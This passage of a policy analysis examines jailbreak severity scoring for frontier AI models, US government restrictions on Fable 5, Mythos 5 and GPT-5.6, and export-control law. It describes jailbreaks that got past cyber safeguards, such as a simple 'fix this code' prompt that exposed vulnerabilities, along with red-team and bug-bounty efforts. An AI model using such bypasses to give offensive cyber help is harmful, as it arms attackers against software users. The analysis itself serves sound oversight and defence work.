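The scores below illustrate how the draft works and aren't official ratings. The first column gives the scores if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find everything Fable revealed. The second gives them if the technique would also have revealed flaws that only a model like Mythos can find.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | If it signals wider access |
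|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Breadth | Scoring has stopped | Moderate: many programs and types of flaw, but one main task |
| Ease of weaponization | Scoring has stopped | Moderate to high: a simple prompt, then some manual work |
| Discoverability | Scoring has stopped | Anywhere from 0 to the maximum |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical |

Discoverability is hard to score because the draft's descriptions of its lowest and highest scores both fit. Amazon is a trusted reporter and at first told only Anthropic and the government, which suggests a 0. But the prompt was just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Programmers type such requests every day, so the technique was effectively public, which suggests the highest score. The highest score seems to fit better, since anyone could have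 come up with the same prompt without hearing about it from Amazon.

If we assume wider access, officials would also have had a reason to raise the severity level, because the jailbreak had no quick remedy if Moussouris was right that any real fix would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic did, however, have a new classifier within three weeks.

The result could be at the bottom of the scale or near the top, depending on whether the bypass could reveal flaws that weaker models miss. The draft scale couldn't have settled the dispute on 12 June because nobody had published that measurement. But it could have helped both sides see that they needed the measurement, and that whether the jailbreak was "narrow" mattered less.

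### When a narrow finding may be the first of many

Officials have to respond before they know how far a technique goes, and the scale gives them little help in scoring a jailbreak whose severity is uncertain. Averaging the level numbers understates a small chance of a severe jailbreak, because severity is supposed to rise exponentially with each level. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a jailbreak is CJS-0 and a 10% chance that it is CJS-4. The average level is 0.4, below even CJS-1. Anthropic says only that each level is "several times" as serious as the last. If we assume a factor of five and count CJS-1 as 1, CJS-2 counts as 5 and CJS-4 as 125. A 10% chance of CJS-4 then counts as 12.5, more than a jailbreak that is certain to be medium (CJS-2).

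Assessors could raise the level to allow for this kind of uncertainty. But the draft ends the scoring if a jailbreak gives zero capability gain, so it is unclear whether they could raise the level in that case. If they can't, the rule is least useful in a case like Amazon's, where the first results look harmless and the worry is about what comes next.

Four days before Anthropic announced its plan, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which proposes a better approach. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. An assessor who has tried the variants can score what the technique does instead of guessing from the first example. This takes time, so officials would still need a provisional score for the first few days, preferably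 with a range and a date for the next review.

### Who chooses the baseline

The measured capability gain depends on what the assessor compares the jailbreak with. The industry had struggled to choose this baseline before the summer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called the choice an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later be a routine part of defence.

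A moving baseline is reasonable, because one fixed in 2021 would forever rate a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell as a serious danger. If attackers can already find a flaw with several other models, blocking Fable from finding it makes defenders' work harder and protects almost nobody. Anthropic supports this argument by citing the US government's position that responsibly disclosing a newly found vulnerability is nearly always in the national interest.

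But the lab that sells the model has an interest in finding a high baseline, and it chooses which rival models to test, how many attempts to give them and how to phrase the requests. If a tester already knows where a flaw is and shows a weaker model only the relevant few lines of code, that model may seem as good as one that could find the flaw in a million lines. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's June comparison because they don't have Amazon's code, though anyone can use most of the models in it. CNAS would give the job of making these comparisons to CAISI and the NSA, which don't sell models. But the administration's hostility towards Anthropic shows that a government assessor may also have reasons to prefer a particular answer.

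It is also unclear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit reports finding 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If jailbroken models count, the lab with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity scores for jailbreaks of other labs' models. Two labs could also each cite the other's jailbroken model to excuse jailbreaks of their own.

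Counting jailbroken rival models makes sense for an official who wants to know how much a particular jailbreak helps attackers, since attackers can use whichever model they can jailbreak first. It would be a poor rule for a lab deciding whether to repair its safeguards, because every lab could wait for the others to repair theirs. An assessor could publish two scores, one that counts jailbroken rivals and one that doesn't. A large difference between them would show that the rivals' safeguards are part of the problem.

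Small gains can also add up. Five successive models might each give attackers slightly more capability than the one before, with each becoming the baseline for the next. No jailbreak would get a high score for capability gain, but attackers would end up with much more capability than they had at the start. Measuring whether the world has become more dangerous therefore requires comparing the newest model with what was available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with its competitors.

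### Whether the scores should be added

Adding the four scores can hide a dangerous combination, because the expected damage from a jailbreak depends on the harm an attack would do multiplied by its likelihood. For example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability has the same total, 5, as one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 1. The first gives experts a severe new capability against one target, while the second gives many people a slight advantage.

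Anthropic can defend adding the scores on the grounds that its scale is logarithmic "in spirit". On a logarithmic scale, such as the Richter scale for earthquakes, each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed number, so adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities. This would justify the sum if a point meant roughly the same multiple on every axis. Anthropic hasn't shown that it does, and would need data on real attacks to find out, so for now the total is a convenient summary of four judgements.

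An assessor could raise the level of the first jailbreak in the example because of the severity of what it produces, but nobody can lower the level of the second. Not allowing reductions makes sense if missing a dangerous jailbreak is worse than overrating a harmless one, but a team with too many overrated reports may get to the dangerous one late.

The rule for zero capability gain creates a more serious problem. A public prompt that works instantly on dozens of tasks is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but with a gain of 1 its high scores on the other three axes count too, and it may rise by several levels. A lab that wants a low rating has an incentive to argue that the gain is zero, and it has to win that argument at the start because it can't lower the level afterwards.

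### What software security learned from CVSS

Nearly two decades of CVSS use show the risk of relying on a single number. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government and much of industry set their repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a method that gives more weight to the circumstances.

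Anthropic's four axes have the same gap, since none of them measures whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's promised response does take this into account. The company says it will start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. An official would want a response well before that point, so evidence of use should also count for less severe jailbreaks.

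The same technique may also be far more dangerous in one product than in another. The newsletter Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. The lab can score the technique, but the company using the model knows which systems the model is connected to. The newsletter's author, who helped found a rival scoring project, doubts that most companies will adjust the score for their own systems, because most didn't do so with CVSS.

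CNAS's proposed assessment has four axes: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people could get hold of it, and its "depth", which the CJS scale also lacks. Depth separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that holds up through a long conversation or a task in which the model acts by itself. In the British tests of Fable 5, AISI had a jailbreak for single answers within hours but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself. A separate score for depth would let officials see that difference.

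### Getting outsiders to report jailbreaks

A lab can score only the jailbreaks it hears about. In July Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies. An earlier Anthropic programme on HackerOne, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the safeguards it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also focuses on universal jailbreaks.

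The Fable programme invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, which better fits the lesson of June. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk fields, and that labs need effective ways for outsiders to report them. A researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak often can't tell whether it could become broader. The lab can check it against stored traffic and other reports, but only if the researcher has a reason to report it.

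The discoverability axis gives labs a reason to treat reporters well, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0. It may also make a lab complacent, because if one researcher found the technique in an afternoon, others may have found it too and told nobody. A better score would depend on how much work the discovery took, and the reporter's silence would lower the score only if that work was hard to repeat.

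### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor, though it admitted knowing little about the details. It objected that the company was trying to set the rules for the whole industry. The newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly argues that a scale owned by the labs will have trouble winning trust, just as a software company's ratings of its own flaws do. It would rather see the work move to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a score for vulnerabilities in AI systems, with founding members from NIST, the NSA, Google and Anthropic, among others. The security firm 0DIN describes its own scoring system for jailbreaks in *Quantifying the Unruly*.

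The Frontier Model Forum later published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that this moved the project from one lab's draft to a body whose members also include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The framework's four components closely resemble Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the framework.

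The Forum scores each component from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The two add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction, which should make it less likely that a nearly useless jailbreak rates highly because it is easy to deploy and well known.

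The Forum's top score for capability gain is also one that testers can check, because a jailbreak gets a 3 if the model becomes about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. For Fable 5, testers would compare the jailbroken model with Mythos 5, which Amazon's researchers had already started to do when they gave both models the same code. For scope, a 3 requires the technique to work in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The Amazon bypass, as published accounts describe it, wouldn't reach that score.

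The baseline still changes with what attackers can already get. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores 0 if criminals already sell that service, but it would score higher if the resulting attack were better than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that labs should handle such jailbreaks through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

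The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware describes it as a standard for companies and mentions no government that has adopted it. If officials adopt it, they will still have to decide who measures the baseline and which rating justifies restricting a model.

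## The kinds of access restriction and the legal powers behind them

Officials who agree that a jailbreak is serious still have to choose what to restrict. They or the lab can block certain functions, admit only certain users, exclude people by nationality, postpone the release or withdraw the whole model. The options differ in whom they protect and whom they burden, and the government has much clearer legal power to impose some than others.

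### Five ways to restrict a model

The narrowest option is to block a function, as Anthropic's classifiers do when they stop Fable 5 from writing exploits. Everyone can still use the model for other work, so the block mainly hinders people whose legitimate requests resemble an attacker's, such as security testers and, since July, some programmers who are only debugging. It reduces the risk that a member of the public gets dangerous help by asking for it. It fails if somebody finds a jailbreak, and it does not stop someone who steals the weights from running the model without the classifiers.

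A lab can also limit the model to vetted users and let them do things it blocks for the public. This prevents outsiders from jailbreaking the model, but it also prevents them from using it, including small companies and foreign defenders who have no contacts at the lab or in Washington. Poor vetting, a stolen password or a dishonest employee can still let an outsider in, and the risk grows with each new member. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 161, roughly the number to which Anthropic had reportedly given Mythos, it is about 80%.

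Restricting a model by nationality should keep it away from foreign armies and intelligence services, though a foreign agent may get around the restriction with a front company or a borrowed account. It also shuts out a hospital in London and leaves an American criminal with access. Enforcement is hard too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it. A lab that can't check nationality has to exclude everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

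Postponing a release gives testers time to find weaknesses. If selected defenders already have the model, they can also repair software before attackers get the same help. Other customers have to wait, and the lab loses revenue. A delay fails if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime, or if nobody uses the time to fix weaknesses in the model or in the software it could be used to attack.

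Withdrawing the whole model works even when nobody yet knows the full extent of a jailbreak. It also does the most harm to legitimate users, since people who use the model to draft letters lose it along with those who use it to defend networks. Attackers keep what they have already learned and can switch to other models. The lab's own staff and agents may still be using the withdrawn model, so accidents during testing remain possible.

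Many decisions combine several of these restrictions. The June directive formally restricted access by nationality, but in practice it withdrew both models. Two weeks later, OpenAI and the White House combined a delay with a list of approved users.

### How the government held back GPT-5.6

On Thursday 25 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the government was approving access to the company's next model "customer by customer". In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a source who said the White House had asked for the limit because of the model's advanced capabilities. The same source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The order against Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department, so AI companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge.

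OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the next day as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. These partners were the roughly 20 customers mentioned earlier, who could use the models through the coding tool Codex or by connecting their own software.

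OpenAI's test results gave officials some grounds for caution. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and built parts of attacks, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI rated it below Critical. Officials had also just imposed controls on Fable because of what it could do without its safeguards, so they would have had trouble explaining why another company could release a similar model unreviewed.

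The reason for also limiting Terra and Luna is less obvious. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.5 had been public since April. But all three new models became much better at exploiting flaws when they had more time to reason, so officials may have wanted to examine the cheaper ones too.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said in the same announcement that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. O'Brien reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected more strongly, saying that political appointees were choosing the customers without any law, process or oversight.

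OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching more customers, but it was right about defenders, because a list of 20 customers leaves out almost everyone who has software to protect.

OpenAI also hoped to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse without disrupting legitimate work. Trusted customers notice when a model refuses normal requests, but they have little reason to attack it, so they can't help much in testing whether the safeguards stop misuse. For that test, OpenAI relied on outside experts and on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip.

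Trump's order of 2 June gave officials no power to impose the limit. It provides for labs and officials to jointly identify "trusted partners" for early access, so a list of first customers was consistent with it. But the order rules out reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Officials also hadn't yet worked out the review process that the order called for.

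OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started, once the administration had approved a broad release. CAISI had evaluated the model, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, Quartz (2026) reports. Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He didn't say what the concerns were, so it's unclear whether reviewers found gaps in the safeguards serious enough to justify making defenders wait 13 days, or only confirmed OpenAI's own results.

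### The approved list for Mythos 5

Hours after OpenAI's announcement on 26 June, Anthropic said that selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 again. The two limited releases looked similar, but they differed legally and in what approved users received.

| | GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | A White House request | A licence requirement, with exemptions by letter |
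| Approved users | About 20 customers | US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure |
| Version | The models OpenAI planned to sell to everyone, with their safeguards | A model with fewer safeguards than Fable 5 |
| How it ended | Public release from 9 July | Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, but access remained limited |

Lutnick exempted the approved organisations and their foreign employees. This in effect replaced a restriction by nationality with one by organisation, and he relied on those employers to know their staff. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A power company that built its security work around Mythos 5 therefore risked losing the model without warning.

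Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that he based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. On 9 July, Quartz still described Mythos 5 as restricted to a narrow set of American organisations.

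In July CNBC's article *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the government planned to make such lists routine. A person familiar with the matter said that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models. Labs would need explicit approval for the partners in an early release. The White House official who denied that the government approves releases also told CNBC that companies alone decide their "timing and scope".

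The official's reply may be legally accurate, but it fits poorly with what had happened in June, when OpenAI changed the timing and scope of a release because the government asked it to. However, CNBC's sources were anonymous and were describing a plan on this point, so their account doesn't prove that officials chose the users of every later model.

### The export-control law that Lutnick used

Lutnick issued his letters under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company normally looks up its product on a public control list to find out whether it needs a licence for a particular destination or customer. Officials change the list by publishing a rule, which can involve a long period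 of public comment.

An "is informed" letter avoids that delay because it takes effect at once. BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but don't have to approve the letters, S&P Global reports.

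Acting quickly and secretly helps when a public rule would prompt a buyer to rush a purchase or reveal a jailbreak to people who might use it. But acting this way also imposes obligations on one company that its competitors don't have, for reasons nobody else can examine. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

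Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited in the letter of 12 June. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

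The second provision concerns particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but says that using this fear to justify a worldwide requirement is unprecedented. The government could answer that a narrower order would be useless online because spies don't identify themselves when they open an account. That is a good practical reason for a broad order, but officials would still have to show that the regulation permits one.

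The first provision isn't limited to certain countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and Kessler testified that the June letter had not gone through interagency review. Commerce might argue that an earlier process had already covered advanced AI, but it would need to identify that process.

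### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law usually deals with things that leave the country or are transferred to foreign recipients. Fable's users sent text to computers that ran the model for Anthropic and got text back, but never received the model itself. Lawyers therefore dispute whether Anthropic exported anything.

The government relies on the "deemed export" rule to restrict access for foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, because the engineer can take the knowledge home. The rule applies only when a company releases technology or source code, the human-readable text of a program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to Fable isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights,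 design or source code. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control, including the model's weights and its answers. The weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Some answers that help with a cyberattack might count as technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items.

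The third possibility is to control any use of the running model, as Lutnick's letter did. This is the hardest to defend, since most answers contain nothing that export law controls. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to justify such a broad ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably hold back the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts as the technical argument.

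Commerce could also argue that users can acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign labs do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable version. Experts can sometimes do this with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. A court might not accept the comparison if distillation turned out to be much easier. Even then, because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

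Past practice also weakens Commerce's case. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but it hasn't become law. BIS had pressed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes it awkward for BIS to claim that it had the power all along, but doesn't prove that it lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

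In November, without the bill, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale reads this as BIS claiming the power to regulate a service, contrary to its earlier guidance. Holland & Knight notes that the rule can apply when a data centre's customer provides AI models to a Chinese company, so it may also affect access to models. But the rule attaches conditions to physical chips, which are on the control list, whereas in June Anthropic hadn't shipped anything to its users. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS may still change it, since comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

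The same rule removed model weights from the control list, but BIS could still send another letter like the one in June, because section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead decide which technical features concern it and publish a temporary classification for models that have them. Every lab would then know in advance whether its next model needed a licence.

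### What a court can review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or have no legal basis. ECRA exempts actions taken under it from most of that law, including the part on court review. A judge may still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but showing that they misjudged the evidence or explained their decision badly isn't enough. A court might therefore never decide whether the Amazon jailbreak was dangerous, which was the main dispute in June.

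Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The company had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. It argued that the directive exceeded what the law allows, a kind of claim that ECRA does not bar.

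Legion also argued that the government was restricting informational materials, which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers. That protection is in a different statute, so it may not help against an order issued under ECRA. The export regulations have a similar exception for software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review thinks Anthropic could plausibly rely on it. But the exception might not apply, because Anthropic had widely distributed only Fable's answers, and never the software that produced them.

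Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Judges generally won't rule on an order that no longer exists, though they may make an exception if the government could easily issue it again. To argue for that exception, Legion could cite the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Even if Legion won, its customers would already have gone without the suspended model for nearly three weeks.

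### What a restriction buys when open models catch up

Officials can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and US law gives them little power over a Chinese lab that publishes one. Restricting an American model therefore keeps a capability from attackers only until an open model offers it too. The UK's AISI has estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open model would match it between August and November.

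Let *R* be the length of the restriction and *G* the time an open model takes to catch up, both counted from the day the lab would otherwise have released its model. The time for which the restriction keeps the capability from attackers is then at most

min(*R*, *G*).

With a lag of four to seven months, a year-long ban would gain at most seven months. The 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 was 6% to 11% of that lag.

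The gap may be smaller in other fields than in hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, 38 days after Fable came out. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark. But the joint British and American assessment mentioned earlier found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. A model can also match Fable without matching Mythos, because Fable's safeguards hold it to about the level of Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

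David Sacks, who had defended the suspension of Fable, called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls but could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. The case against long restrictions is strong because their drawbacks continue after the benefit has ended. A restriction of a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix their systems, because someone who downloads an equally capable open model in October can't use it to exploit a flaw that was fixed in May.

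The value of such a head start depends on who gets the model early. If an American company finds a flaw in a widely used program, the fix protects users everywhere, so a short list of well-chosen organisations can do a lot of good. But those organisations may never examine the software that runs a foreign hospital or a small town's water system. The owners of those systems would need their own access, or someone to check the software for them.

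The White House left open models out of the testing framework it finalised in August. Axios reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define state of the art. There is a practical case for this exemption while open models trail closed ones, because tests of closed models give officials some months' warning of what open ones will be able to do. Exempting American labs' open models is riskier, because a lab could publish the weights of a leading model without a government review under the framework. Officials might then be unable to restrict the model under export law, because the law's exception for widely disseminated software would probably apply once anyone could download the weights.

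## Whether the labs' cooperation is voluntary

In June 2026 the government got two labs to hold back new models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a legal order, while the White House only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but two weeks earlier it had watched Anthropic lose its best products. OpenAI's agreement was therefore voluntary in the legal sense, though it may not have been free of pressure.

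### Choices, requests, promises and duties

Suppose a restaurant closes early on the night of a football final. The owner may have made a free choice because she expects drunken crowds. Or the police may have asked her to close. If her alcohol licence is up for renewal next month and the city always consults the police about renewals, an unspoken threat backs their request. She may instead have made a negotiated promise to close early in return for permission to put tables on the pavement. Or she may have a legal duty, because the city requires every restaurant on the street to close by ten. A passer-by can't tell which of these is the reason, because the restaurant closes at the same time in all four cases.

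The labs' dealings with the government range from voluntary decisions to legal obligations. Anthropic appears to have decided on its own in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a government request, and Anthropic made promises while negotiating over its suspended models. The directive of 12 June imposed a legal duty.

A negotiated promise can be free or forced, depending on what would have happened without a deal. Let *b* be what a lab gains from cooperating, such as help in finding flaws, and let *c* be what cooperating costs it. Let *D* be the damage to the lab if the government restricts its model, and *q* the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that. A lab that follows its own interests cooperates when

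*b* + *q* × *D* > *c*.

If the benefit of cooperating (*b*) is greater than the cost (*c*), the lab would cooperate without any threat. If the benefit is smaller, only the threat can explain why the lab agreed. Suppose cooperation costs the lab $50 million and brings in $20 million, and a restriction would cost it $1 billion. The lab will then cooperate if refusing raises the chance of a restriction by more than 3 percentage points, a threat small enough to work without anyone mentioning it.

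Nobody outside the labs knows these amounts, but outsiders can look at what the labs did before the government threatened anyone and which requests the labs objected to.

### What the executive order provides

The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the basis for most of this cooperation. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold. Skill in biology or chemistry doesn't count. The director of the NSA sets the threshold through a classified benchmarking process, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has only a consulting role.

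The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a lab may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are secret.

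Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework was to let a lab ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the trusted partners who get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the lab gives the model to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe them as coming before the public release, but the public may wait longer. If a lab gave officials the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview for partners, as long as the one for GPT-5.6, it would launch the model 43 days after giving it to the government.

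The order also required the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, so that companies don't all report the same flaw in a popular program while nobody checks a less popular one. It is also meant to confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs to make and distribute first. Ropes & Gray warns members that a court might later demand the vulnerability data they share, though a 2015 law may protect some of it. The order gives the clearinghouse no part in choosing who receives a new model, so the plan that CNBC reported in July would have extended its role.

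Another clause bars using the order's section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Reason, 2026) argues that this clause means nothing if officials can severely restrict a model after its release whenever they feel alarmed. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and calls the directive against Anthropic the preclearance regime that the order ruled out.

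The clause is narrower than this criticism suggests. It limits only what officials may do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. Lutnick's letter, sent ten days after the signing, therefore did not violate the text of the order, although it removed much of the protection a lab might have thought the clause gave. A lab also cannot enforce any part of the order in court.

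The order also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay on the market after the review. Anthropic released Fable only a week after the signing, when officials still had almost two months to design the framework. Their complaint that Anthropic hadn't "honored" the order is hard to assess because there was no procedure to follow yet, though Anthropic could still have offered them 30 days with the model.

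### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The order had called for officials to design it with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a briefing in early August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies may still have influenced it indirectly, because people expected it to resemble the tests already under way, and Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the order.

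The public knows little about what the framework contains. CBS News reported on 10 September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The White House didn't answer repeated questions from CBS News, so mostly others have made the case for secrecy.

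Part of that case is strong. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would keep private anyway. Secret benchmarks are also harder to game, since a lab that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. The column also argues that there is not much to hide yet, because the science of testing models is so new.

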